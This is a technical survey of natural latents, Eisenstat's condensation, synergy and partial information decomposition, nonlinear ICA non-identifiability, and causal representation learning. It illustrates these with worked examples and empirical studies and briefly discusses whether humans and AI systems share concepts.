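- **redundancy**, which holds if each observed variable is enough by itself to determine the latent variable, so $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) = 0$ for every i

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The topic is a natural latent, but the tainted food in the troupe example is not, because it mediates between the two illnesses but cannot be determined from either one alone. The food variable has 0.47 bits of entropy, and 0.31 bits remain after learning whether one actor is ill.

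The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and Λ′ is redundant, so that $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Given Λ, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both equal Λ′, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Λ′ is therefore constant for each value of Λ, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

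If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

The first term on the right is the failure of mediation and the other two are the failures of redundancy.

It follows that a natural latent is a function of every mediator, and that every redundant variable is a function of the natural latent. Two natural latents over the same observed variables must therefore determine each other, so they differ only in how their values are labeled.

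This answers half of Alice's question. If her latent variable is natural and Bob's mediates, then hers is a function of his. The other half is that nothing weaker will do. Bob is free to use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, since $X_1$ trivially mediates: once we know it, nothing about it remains to depend on $X_2$. For Alice's guarantee to cover this case, her latent variable must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have chosen $X_2$, so it must be a function of $X_2$ too. That is the redundancy condition. (Alice's latent variable must also mediate, or she could meet the guarantee with a constant, which is a function of everything.)

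### A biased coin, and when natural latents exist

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the errors with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. Let Λ be the bias and Λ′ the median of the first batch.

The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. The first batch determines its own median, but the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median. This is because a thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves substantial uncertainty only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then at most 1 bit.

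If each batch contributes an error of at most 0.058 bits, then by the theorem the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch contributes no error, so the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits.

The median is nearly redundant but far from a natural latent. The two batches share almost 4 bits of information about the bias, and the median accounts for less than one of them. Recording the proportion of heads in finer divisions improves mediation but worsens redundancy. If we record which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 the proportion falls in, we account for nearly 3 of the shared bits, but the batches may now disagree near any of nine boundaries, and the redundancy error rises to about 0.4 bits.

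An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observed variable alone, $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$, and the variables are independent given its value. The toy dataset meets this condition because every word belongs to one topic. If the word "crane" were added to both lists, it could appear alongside both "cat" and "hammer". Any quantity that can be computed from either word would then have to take the same value for "cat", "crane" and "hammer", and by extension for every word. Only a constant does this, and the words are not independent given a constant, so even one rare shared word rules out an exact natural latent. If "crane" makes up only 1% of words, though, the topic is still a good approximate latent, because a single word leaves just 0.01 bits of uncertainty about it on average.

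Many familiar latent variables are not even approximately natural latents. General intelligence in Spearman's model mediates between four test scores, but no single score is enough to estimate it closely. Grouping the observed variables can help. Suppose twenty people eat at each of two tables in the troupe's restaurant, with the same probabilities of illness as the actors. About 16 people at each table would fall ill if the food was tainted and about 2 if it was not, so an observer could tell almost certainly from either table whether the food was tainted. The state of the food is then very nearly a natural latent over the two tables, although it is not one over the individual diners.

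Wentworth and Lorell give temperature as an example from physics. Each small region of a gas at equilibrium contains enough molecules to reveal the temperature very precisely, and the detailed states of regions far enough apart are roughly independent given the temperature.

### Condensation

A single natural latent must connect all the observed variables, but most data have some structure that spans all the variables and some that involves only a subset of them. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from 2025, allows for both by providing one latent variable for every subset of the observed variables, though most of these latent variables can be empty.

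*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares the idea to organising notebooks. Clerks at an information desk answer questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to keep the pile small. Material that serves several questions belongs in a shared notebook, because separate copies would make the pile bigger whenever someone asked those questions together. But a notebook tagged with too many questions gets fetched when nobody needs it.

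In the version with random variables, the questions are the observed variables and the notebooks are the latent variables. Write $Y_A$ for the latent variable attached to subset A. The latent variables whose subsets contain $X_i$ must together be enough to reconstruct $X_i$. The cost of asking about a set S is the conditioned score,

$$\chi(S) = \sum_{A \cap S \neq \emptyset} H\big(Y_A \mid Y_B \text{ for all } B \supsetneq A\big).$$

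The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook always has the more general ones too. The score is at least $H(X_S)$, the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if its score equals this minimum for every $S$.

Kirchner works out the cost, in bits, of several questions about the three words:

| Where the topic is stored | First word | First two words | All three |
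|---|---|---|---|
| Separately inside each word | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Once, shared by all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shared by the second and third words only | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only the second arrangement is perfect. Ordinary compression would not distinguish it from putting all 4 bits into one block shared by the three words, because compression considers only how many bits must be read to retrieve everything. With the single block, however, anyone who wanted only the first word would have to read 4 bits to get 2.

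Eisenstat's agreement theorem concerns two perfect condensations of the same observed variables. For any subset A of those variables, the latent variable for A and those for all larger subsets containing A, taken together, determine the matching combination in the other condensation, and vice versa. The individual latent variables can differ. For example, one observer might write 0 for "cat" and "hammer" and 1 for "dog" and "saw", while another writes 0 for "cat" and "saw" and 1 for "dog" and "hammer". Their codes differ for tools, but either code identifies the word when combined with the topic (animals or tools). An approximate version of the theorem covers condensations that are close to perfect and allows some information to leak into neighbouring latent variables.

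Clustering shows how this works with several levels. Suppose 36 points on a plane form four clusters of the same shape, and nearby clusters form two groups. A good condensation stores the shape with all the points, the centre of each group with that group's points, the centre of each cluster with that cluster's points, and the remaining noise with the individual points. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones may fit the full dataset equally well, but it scores badly on small subsets because it has to produce many irrelevant points first. The good condensation is still imperfect, because one point gives only a rough idea of where its cluster's centre is.

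Natural latents are a special case of condensations. A natural latent over some observed variables becomes a condensation if we attach it to the full set, attach each observed variable to itself, and leave everything else empty. The agreement theorem then implies that any two natural latents determine each other. A condensation gives us something weaker than a natural latent. Taken together, its latent variables that affect more than one observed variable mediate between the observed variables, but determining them may take all but one of the observed variables, rather than any single one.

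### Where condensation runs into trouble

The theorem is most informative when the large-scale and small-scale latent variables differ greatly in scale. In a picture of a tree, one latent variable might describe the position of the whole tree and another the shape of a big branch, which is not much smaller than the tree. An observer who cannot see the area around the branch may also be unsure of the tree's position, so the two variables are hard to separate.

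A random walk is a cleaner example. Each position is one step up or down from the last, so given the position at any moment, the past and future are independent. One observer might describe the walk by its position halfway through, then at the quarter points, and so on. Another might divide it at different moments. Both descriptions are reasonable, but their variables do not match one to one. We can expect at most that a few of one observer's variables will roughly determine each of the other's. Systems with structure at every scale, such as a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, raise the same difficulty. So far, the best examples of near-perfect condensation are artificial, such as observed variables that are sums of die rolls.

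The theory also has a version for particular strings of data, which uses the lengths of computer programs in place of entropies. Gillen, in *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, considers a random string in which 70% of the digits are 1. Ideally, one latent string would hold the 70% figure and a short one would hold each digit. But every latent string takes up at least 1 bit, while each digit contains only 0.88 bits on average. Storing the digits separately therefore fails to use the fact that 1s are more common, and storing them in blocks means reading a whole block to look up one digit.

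Demski raises broader objections. The theory accounts for the effort of fetching information but not of computing with it. The results also depend on a rather artificial rule for fetching notebooks. If clerks could choose which notebooks to open, the most efficient system would store a separate compressed answer to every possible combination of questions, with no shared concepts.

Kirchner tested the conditioned score on small language models, including GPT-2 small. The observed variables were the words at fixed positions in a passage, and the candidate latent variables came from the model's internal activations. On the openings of children's stories, yes-or-no features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions) saved more bits than principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Both saved more than random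 directions. When the shared variable was the identity of the first word, out of 50 possibilities, principal components saved more bits than the yes-or-no features, each of which covered just one or two of the 50 words. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing the words separately. Word position is a poor choice of observed variable for such passages, because the fifth word of one has little in common with the fifth word of another.

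The experiment suggests that the score is a sensible way to compare methods. It did not test whether two methods that score well find the same concepts, which is what the agreement theorem is about.

### Information that exists only in combination

Some dependence involves no shared information. Let X and Y be independent fair coins, coded as 0 or 1, and let Z be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Any two of these variables are independent, but any two determine the third. Neither X nor Y alone carries any information about Z, but together they carry 1 bit, and information available only from the combination is called synergy.

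Natural latents and condensation both work poorly for three bits where two are fair and independent and the third is their XOR. The three bits have a total correlation of 1 bit, but they have no natural latent, because no two of them have anything in common and so any redundant variable is constant. They have no perfect condensation either. If each bit is stored separately, retrieving all three means reading 3 bits, although their joint entropy is 2. Any scheme that avoids this has to read more bits than necessary to retrieve some smaller subset.

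Synergy matters because many concepts depend on how parts fit together. Ruthenis (2025) uses the example of a dog in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*. A head, a paw or a strand of DNA is enough to identify a dog, but a single atom is not. "Dog" is therefore redundant across these larger parts, and each part is a synergistic combination of atoms.

Ruthenis proposes a procedure for separating the two kinds of information:

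1. For every set of variables, define a synergistic variable that holds what the set reveals jointly but no smaller part of it reveals.
2. Add these to the original variables.
3. For every subset of this enlarged collection, define a variable that holds the information present in all its members.
4. Remove from each of these whatever a variable for a larger subset already holds, and delete any that end up empty.

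This leaves a hierarchy, with the most widely shared information at the top and information unique to one variable at the bottom. Computing it directly is infeasible for large systems, because even 30 variables have more than a billion subsets.

The aim of Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) is a model of the world that people could read like a large, well-organised program, with no AI agent attached. People could then use the knowledge in it to help work out how to make advanced AI safe. Ruthenis argues that people already understand complicated things by breaking them into simple parts, so the world must have a structure that allows this, and the shortest description of enough data would have to use that structure. If the description had to be in a programming language that people can read, it would define unfamiliar concepts step by step from familiar ones.

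Demski's account of condensation gives a reason for doubt, which is that the shortest program that reproduces some data may be unintelligible, because the definition of compression does not reward clarity. Ruthenis lists two further problems: recognising the same concept when it appears in a new place, and sorting raw data into sets that share a structure. By Ruthenis's account, the first had no formal statement in 2025 and work on the second had barely begun.

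Step 1 of the procedure has a more immediate problem. Two independent coin flips contain 2 bits, but adding their exclusive-or as a third variable lengthens the description to 3 bits. Ruthenis suggests that the extra bit may describe the system rather than the values of its variables, but says this idea is tentative and may be confused.

Information theorists have met the same problem in partial information decomposition. For two sources and a target T, the goal is to split the information into a redundant part R, two unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$, and a synergistic part C:

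$$I(S_1,S_2;T) = R + U_1 + U_2 + C, \qquad I(S_1;T) = R + U_1, \qquad I(S_2;T) = R + U_2.$$

These are three equations in four unknowns, so we need a separate definition of redundancy. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) lists the usual requirements. The parts must add up to the whole, the order of the sources must not matter, redundancy must not grow when we add a source, and the redundancy of a single source must equal its mutual information with the target.

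With three sources, reasonable requirements for a decomposition conflict. Let X and Y be independent fair bits and Z their exclusive-or. The sources are X, Y and Z, and the target is the list of all three values. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target is equivalent to a list of any two. It seems obvious that two independent sources have no redundant information about a target that just lists their values. Every pair of sources is independent, so each source contributes 1 bit that the others don't, for a total of 3 bits. But the target has only 2 bits of entropy, so some other part must be negative. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that this kind of conflict arises with any number of sources from three up. It also proves that, even with two sources, no decomposition can have non-negative parts, obey a chain rule for the target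 and stay the same when we re-encode the variables. Any two of these properties are compatible.

Allowing negative parts would not help Ruthenis, who needs actual variables, because no discrete variable has negative entropy. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) argues that the rule that the parts must add up to the total has to change. In the exclusive-or example, each variable gets 1 bit of synergistic information from the other two, which adds up to 3 bits in a system that contains 2. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems that have identical parts under any decomposition of the usual type but different total information, so no formula could recover the total from the parts.

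These results rule out a decomposition that works for every system, but one may still exist for systems with little synergy or especially clean structure. Ruthenis expects the real world to be clean enough, though nobody has shown that it is.

### Would people and AI systems share concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the structure of the world leads many kinds of mind to use roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell cite several observations in its favour. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely meanings beforehand. Researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks. Separately trained networks develop similar internal representations, and engineers can sometimes merge the networks.

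Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why different minds might come to use natural latents in particular. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it suits a system that must predict one part of the world from another but can pass on only a little information. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it suits a system that cannot rely on any single input. The argument is intuitive, and it is weaker for a system with plenty of capacity and reliable inputs.

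If the hypothesis is true, it could make AI systems easier to direct and to check. A hospital would want an AI's goal to be patients' health rather than good readings on their monitors. Suppose health is a natural latent over two bodies of evidence, such as blood tests and physical examinations. If the AI makes the same predictions about this evidence as doctors do, and its latent variables account for the dependence between the test results and the examination findings, then some function of those variables gives the patient's health. The hospital could use that function to state the goal and to read the AI's estimate of a patient's health.

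The theorem does not provide a way to find this function or a limit on how complicated it can be. In the proof, Bob's latent variable can be a complete copy of the raw data. A system that only stored every blood test would satisfy the conditions, and health would be a function of what it stored, but the hospital would still have to work out that function, which is what it wanted help with. Condensation penalises such copying, but it also does not account for how much computation is needed.

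The condition that both observers make the same predictions is also demanding. A highly capable AI would be useful largely because it predicts some things better than people do, and the guarantee does not cover those things. Even small differences in prediction can matter. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that two computers hold the same random 1,000-bit password and otherwise expects both to be blank, while Bob is certain that both are blank. Their predictions differ over only 1% of the probability, but Alice's latent variable has about 10 bits of entropy and nothing in Bob's model corresponds to it.

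Redundancy may be absent for the concepts that matter most. Whether a patient freely agreed to an operation, or whether an AI's report is honest, may not show up reliably in any one body of evidence, let alone in two. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, is hardest in such cases. Looking at larger bodies of evidence may help, as it did with the diners, but only if the evidence exists.

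The observed convergence is also weaker support than it first appears, because today's networks learn by similar methods from much of the same text and images, and that text already uses human concepts. A language model may represent dogs because people write about dogs, rather than because any mind would find the concept useful. Babies may likewise form the same concepts because they have similar brains. A better test would compare systems with little in common in design or data and check whether their latent variables predict each other. Kirchner suggests the more modest experiment of training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and seeing whether they find the same concepts. That would test whether the method is stable, but the two would still have learned from the same data.

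## Why unlabelled data cannot fix nonlinear latent variables, and what extra variation does

Two networks can fit the same data equally well and still find different latent variables. If the observed variables can be any smooth function of the latent ones, and all the data come from one fixed distribution, no amount of data will show which network is right. This matters because images and text are rarely linear in the latent variables people want to recover. For example, moving a cup across a photograph changes the pixels in a way that no weighted sum describes.

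A small example proves the point. Let verbal skill V and spatial skill S be independent and Gaussian with variance 1, and plot each pupil as a point. Now turn each point around the origin by 90 degrees for every unit of its distance r from the origin:

$$A = V\cos\tfrac{\pi r}{2} - S\sin\tfrac{\pi r}{2}, \qquad B = V\sin\tfrac{\pi r}{2} + S\cos\tfrac{\pi r}{2}, \qquad r=\sqrt{V^2+S^2}.$$

Three pupils with S = 0 and with V equal to 1, 2 and 3 have (A, B) values of (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −3). Changing verbal skill alone therefore changes both new variables, and in no consistent direction.

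Yet A and B are also independent and Gaussian with variance 1. The joint density of V and S is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-r^2/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. The twist rotates each ring of points about the origin, so it changes neither distances from the origin nor areas. A and B therefore have the joint density $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(A^2+B^2)/2}$, which is a product of two standard Gaussians.

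The twist is also reversible, because it leaves r unchanged, and r determines how far to turn each point back. So if the test scores are a function of V and S, they are also a function of A and B. This second description is usually ruled out if we allow only linear functions, but it is as good as the first if we allow any smooth function.

Non-Gaussian data let us recover the latent variables in the linear case, but not in the nonlinear case. Suppose V and S are independent and uniform. We can convert each pupil's percentile on each skill into the matching Gaussian value, rotate by 45 degrees, and convert back. A pupil at the 90th percentile for V and the 50th for S has Gaussian values of 1.28 and 0, which become 0.91 and 0.91, or the 82nd percentile on both new variables. The new variables are also independent and uniform, but each mixes both skills. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear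 ICA* (2022) explains that a nonlinear transformation can give each source any distribution we like, including a Gaussian one, so the original shape of the distribution doesn't help us identify the sources.

### Any observed variable can pass as a latent one

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function. The general construction in their 1999 journal paper extends one that the mathematician Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. For two observed variables, as *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains, it keeps $X_1$ and replaces $X_2$ with

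$$Z = P(X_2 < x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

With test scores, this means ranking each pupil's arithmetic score among pupils who have the same vocabulary score. At every vocabulary score, the ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a pupil's rank is independent of the vocabulary score. Together, the vocabulary score and the rank determine both original scores. A third test adds a third independent variable, the pupil's rank among those who match on the first two tests, and further tests work the same way.

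This answer treats the vocabulary score itself as a latent variable, yet nothing in the data shows that it is wrong. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result absurd, since independence alone would let any observed variable count as an independent component. Starting with arithmetic instead of vocabulary gives a different answer, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes. We could also start with an arbitrary function of both scores. And because we can stretch each new variable separately, we can give the false latent variables exactly the same distributions as the true ones, so knowing those distributions in advance would not help.

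### Twelve thousand trained models

For years, many researchers hoped that neural networks would find the right latent variables anyway. They called a representation disentangled if changing one true latent variable changed only one of the numbers the network used to describe an image. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) gave two strong reasons to doubt this hope in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

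The theorem shows that, for two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many reversible transformations leave the variables' joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. A method that uses only the data cannot tell whether the original variables or the mixed ones generated it, so it must fail in at least one of those two cases.

The theorem leaves open whether real images have some structure that helps networks find the right latent variables. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, in which one network compresses each image into a few numbers (here ten) and another rebuilds the image from them. They compared six methods, most of which penalise dependence between the numbers. They ran each method at six penalty strengths on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total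 of 12,600 models. All the datasets had known latent variables, so the researchers could score each model.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels. Measures such as how accurately a model rebuilt its images helped little. They also tried picking the setting that had scored best in an earlier run. On the same dataset with the same scoring rule, this did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials. That fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when both the dataset and the scoring rule differed.

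An encoder of this kind outputs a mean and a spread for each number, then draws a random sample. Stronger penalties generally made the sampled values less correlated with each other, but for most methods they made the means, which people normally use as the representation, more correlated. Models that scored better also did not reliably need fewer labelled examples to learn a new task.

These experiments used small, mostly artificial images and the methods of their time, so later networks may behave differently. The theorem still applies to any later method that relies on independence in data from one fixed distribution. Later work has instead added assumptions, some restricting how the latent variables produce the observed ones and others requiring data in which the latent variables' distribution changes.

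### Restricting the mixing function

Independent mechanism analysis assumes that small changes in different latent variables move the observed variables in perpendicular directions. The twist breaks this assumption because it turns outer rings further than inner ones, which shears the plane so that the directions are no longer perpendicular. According to *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023), the assumption provably rules out both the ranking construction and the rotation of Gaussianised variables, but it was still unknown whether it rules out every false solution.

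*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) goes further by proving that a similar assumption leaves only a single fixed rotation undetermined, and that requiring at most one Gaussian latent variable removes that ambiguity as well, as in linear ICA. The assumption must also limit how the mixing function stretches each latent variable. Otherwise we could rewrite two Gaussian variables as uniform ones, and the non-Gaussianity requirement would exclude nothing.

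Perpendicular effects are hard to justify for four test scores, since several skills may well affect the same tests in similar ways. They are more plausible for images, because random directions in a space of thousands of pixels are nearly perpendicular. But the effects of latent variables aren't random directions. For example, a brighter lamp and a wider camera aperture both lighten the whole picture.

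Restricting the graph can also help. If two of the four tests depend only on V and the other two only on S, as in the earlier example, the twist is ruled out. The structural sparsity proposal also assumes that each latent variable influences only some of the observed ones.

### Variation from schools, labels and time

The impossibility results assume that every case comes from the same distribution, independently of the others. Suppose instead that our pupils come from three schools. In the first, both skills have variance 1. In the second, verbal skill has variance 4, and in the third, spatial skill has variance 4. Skills produce test scores in the same way in all three schools.

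The twist no longer works. In the second school, the cloud of points is an ellipse, and twisting it produces a spiral in which A and B are dependent. More generally, let x be the observed variables, $s_i$ the latent ones and u the school, with school 0 as the baseline. If the latent variables are independent within each school, then

$$\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x \mid 0) = \sum_i \big[\log p_i(s_i \mid u) - \log p_i(s_i \mid 0)\big].$$

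The mixing function contributes the same term to both densities on the left, so that term cancels, however complicated the function is. We can estimate the left-hand side by training a classifier to guess a pupil's school from the test scores. With equal numbers of pupils from two schools, the log-odds of one school over the other, given the scores, exactly equal the left-hand side.

Comparing the second school with the first gives $\tfrac{3}{8}V^2 - \log 2$, so we can find the size of V for each pupil without knowing how the tests work. Comparing the third school with the first does the same for S. Continuity determines the signs, except for which end of each scale to call positive. If every school changed both variances, each comparison would give a different weighted sum of $V^2$ and $S^2$. Linear ICA could then separate the two squares, because they are independent and non-Gaussian.

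The extra variation must affect the latent variables differently. In a school where both skills had variance 4, the cloud would still be round and the twist would fit as well as before. The school is an auxiliary variable, and *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) lists time stamps and class labels as other examples. Whichever one we use, the latent variables must be independent given its value. We can then recover the latent variables up to their order and the choice of scale for each.

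In a time series, the recent past can play the same role. If verbal skill changes slowly from week to week and spatial skill changes fast, the twisted variables A and B will generally not change independently of each other, because last week's B will help to predict this week's A. Hyvärinen's *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, describes two identifiable methods of this type, from 2016 and 2017, which make different assumptions about time.

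### Latent variables that affect each other

Nonlinear ICA is designed to find independent variables, but the variables we want to recover often influence one another. If verbal skill V influences numerical skill N, so that N = 0.5V + η, ICA is designed to find V and η, the part of N that V does not explain, but a teacher wants to know about N. Causal representation learning tries to recover dependent variables like V and N, together with the graph that connects them.

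Most of its guarantees require interventions on the latent variables. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes perfect interventions from soft ones. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, as giving N a random value regardless of V would. A soft intervention may only change how the variable depends on those causes, as a course that makes numerical skill depend less on reading would.

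In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) study pairs of observations from before and after an intervention. Nobody needs to record which variable the intervention set. Suppose a pupil has V = 1 and η = 0.2, so N = 0.7. If an intervention sets V to 3, N rises to 1.7 but η is still 0.2. If it instead sets N to 2, V stays at 1 and η would have to be 1.5 to explain the new N. In each case, only one of the two noise terms changes, even though the first intervention changes both skills. A network can therefore look for a description in which only one noise term changes within each pair.

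Brehmer and colleagues prove that such pairs identify the latent variables and their graph, up to names and scales. They assume that each intervention is perfect and affects at most one variable, that every variable is a target in some pairs, and that the observations determine the latent values exactly. Everything else about the pupil, including all the other noise terms, must also stay the same across each pair. This condition is easiest to meet in a simulator. A video of someone operating light switches comes close to meeting it, but two photographs of a street taken an hour apart do not.

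In practice, the graph and the variables are hard to learn together, because each is hard to find without the other. Brehmer and colleagues found that a network with an explicit graph could get stuck on a wrong graph during training. They had more success with a network that learns how noise terms produce the variables and leaves the graph implicit until training ends. This second network recovered the variables and the graph from simulated images of a robot arm pressing connected light switches.

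#### Separate datasets in place of pairs

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, do without matched pairs. They use separate datasets, or environments, each with different cases. The relations among the latent variables may take any smooth form, and so may the mixing function, provided it is invertible.

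Their general theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each latent variable. Take two environments that both intervene on variable i, giving it the densities $p_i'$ and $p_i''$. All the other causal mechanisms are the same in both, and so is the mixing function, so they cancel:

$$\log p''(x) - \log p'(x) = \log p_i''(v_i) - \log p_i'(v_i).$$

The right-hand side depends on $v_i$ alone. If one intervention gives numerical skill, N, a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other gives it mean 1 and the same variance, the difference is N − ½. We can then compute numerical skill from the observed data, even though we never measured it and do not know which skill the two environments changed. The theorem requires the difference to keep rising or keep falling as $v_i$ increases, so that each value of $v_i$ gives a different result.

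The difference between data from one intervention and undisturbed data would involve both skills, because numerical skill still depends on verbal skill in the undisturbed data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, with only two latent variables, one perfect intervention on each is still enough when combined with undisturbed data, unless the mechanisms happen to match in a finely tuned way.

In 50 simulated examples with two latent variables, models with the correct graph and intervention targets usually fit new data best, and only these models recovered the variables almost perfectly. Even perfect recovery leaves the scale of each variable unknown, so we cannot use it to predict how many points a course will add to numerical skill. It does determine an information-based measure of how strongly each variable influences another.

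For ten latent variables, the general theorem needs twenty environments, and we must know which two belong together. Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, remove the need to know the pairing if undisturbed data are also available. They also compare earlier guarantees, and some of these show how stronger assumptions about the latent variables or the mixing can replace interventions:

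| Mixing function | Relations among latent variables | Interventions on each | What the data identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear, Gaussian | One soft | Neither graph nor variables |
| Linear | Linear, Gaussian | One perfect | Graph and variables |
| Linear | Nonlinear | One soft | Graph, with some variables still mixed |
| Any smooth, invertible | Linear, Gaussian | One perfect | Graph and variables |
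| Any smooth, invertible | Any smooth | Two perfect | Graph and variables |

Knowing something about the latent graph can help too. Varıcı and colleagues cite Jiang and Aragam, who identify graphs of a restricted type without recovering the latent variables, and Liang and colleagues, who recover the variables when the graph is already known.

### What weaker data leave mixed

The requirement for perfect interventions on single latent variables is hard to meet. If we don't yet know what the latent variables are, it is hard to see how we could change exactly one of them. Researchers have therefore tried to work with weaker requirements.

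One idea is to look for a representation that predicts some outcome equally well in every environment, since the direct causes of an outcome should go on predicting it when other things change. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, prove that this is not enough to identify the latent variables, even with unlimited interventions on all of them. Let the observed variables be $X = g(Z)$ and the outcome $Y = f(Z)$ plus noise. The best predictor of Y across all these environments is $f \circ g^{-1}$, which first recovers Z and then predicts from it. But for any reversible transformation Ψ,

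$$f \circ g^{-1} = (f \circ \Psi^{-1}) \circ (\Psi \circ g^{-1}).$$

One network can therefore output a scrambled version of Z and the next can unscramble it without changing the predictions. The twist is one such Ψ.

Requiring the predictor to be linear does not solve the problem. If an exam mark depends only on verbal skill, V, we can replace S with S + V³ and leave V unchanged. The predictor is still linear, but the second variable now mixes S and V. This mixing does not harm the predictions, so someone who only wants good predictions in new conditions may not need the true latent variables.

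Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, study what we can learn from environments that differ arbitrarily, without perfect interventions. For linear models with linear mixing and suitable non-Gaussian noise, they show that as many environments as there are latent variables can be enough to recover the whole graph. The environments must differ enough from one another, and it helps if each one changes many things at once. With soft interventions on one variable at a time, the number of environments required can grow with the square of the number of latent variables.

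Some of the variables themselves stay mixed with their causes, however. Suppose that in environment k,

$$N = a_k V + \eta,$$

and that numerical skill affects no other latent variable. Define N′ = N + cV for any number c. Then

$$N' = (a_k + c)V + \eta,$$

which has the same form, the same noise and, unless some $a_k + c$ is zero, the same graph. If the effects in three schools are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, then setting c = −1 turns them into −0.5, −0.2 and −0.7. The data reveal how much the effect differs between schools, up to a choice of units, but not whether verbal skill helps or harms numerical skill.

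One perfect intervention on N would distinguish N from N′, because N would become independent of V, while N′ would still depend on V unless c were zero. A further latent variable can also distinguish them. If N directly affects spatial skill but V does not, then rewriting N as N′ − cV would add an arrow from V to spatial skill, and the graph would no longer match. In general, a variable can be mixed with one of its direct causes only when that cause also directly affects everything the variable directly affects.

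Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable in their setting. The ambiguity also remains in nonlinear models when each latent variable undergoes several soft interventions, no matter how close those interventions are to perfect ones. In simulations with five to ten latent variables, their linear algorithm recovered about 80% of the models, up to this ambiguity.

### A test with real light

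Most papers test their methods on data simulated to satisfy the methods' assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a physical device, a long chamber with a lamp at one end, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The five latent variables are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set these values but hid them from the methods, which had to recover the variables.

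A network trained with labels could recover all five settings from the images, so the images contain the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues also built a noise-free simulator of the device, which let them separate problems with real measurements from problems that occur even under ideal conditions. None of the three methods they tested consistently recovered the settings.

The first used environments with an intervention on each setting in turn. The average correlation between the recovered variables and the true ones was 0.891 on simulated images but 0.285 on real images, where five runs with different random starting points gave very different graphs. The settings followed the linear Gaussian model that the method assumes, so the main difference was the noise. The method also assumes that the same settings always produce the same image, but the real lamp flickers 2,000 times a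 second and the camera adds noise. Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise makes it harder to detect which latent variable an intervention has changed.

The second method looks for latent variables that two sets of measurements share. It recovered the three colours from the camera and a group of light sensors, even though those sensor readings did not meet its assumptions. It failed to recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, where the assumptions were closer to true. This is probably because the brightness of the image depends mainly on the difference between the two angles, and the separate angles show up only in faint reflections near the edge. A network trained with labels can learn to use these reflections, but one trained only to find shared information may not.

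The third method, CITRIS, uses observations of a system over time and is given the latent variable that each intervention changes. Even so, the variables it assigned to the five settings explained on average only 9% of the settings' variation. Real-world noise can't be the main problem, because the figure was only 12% on simulated data without that noise.

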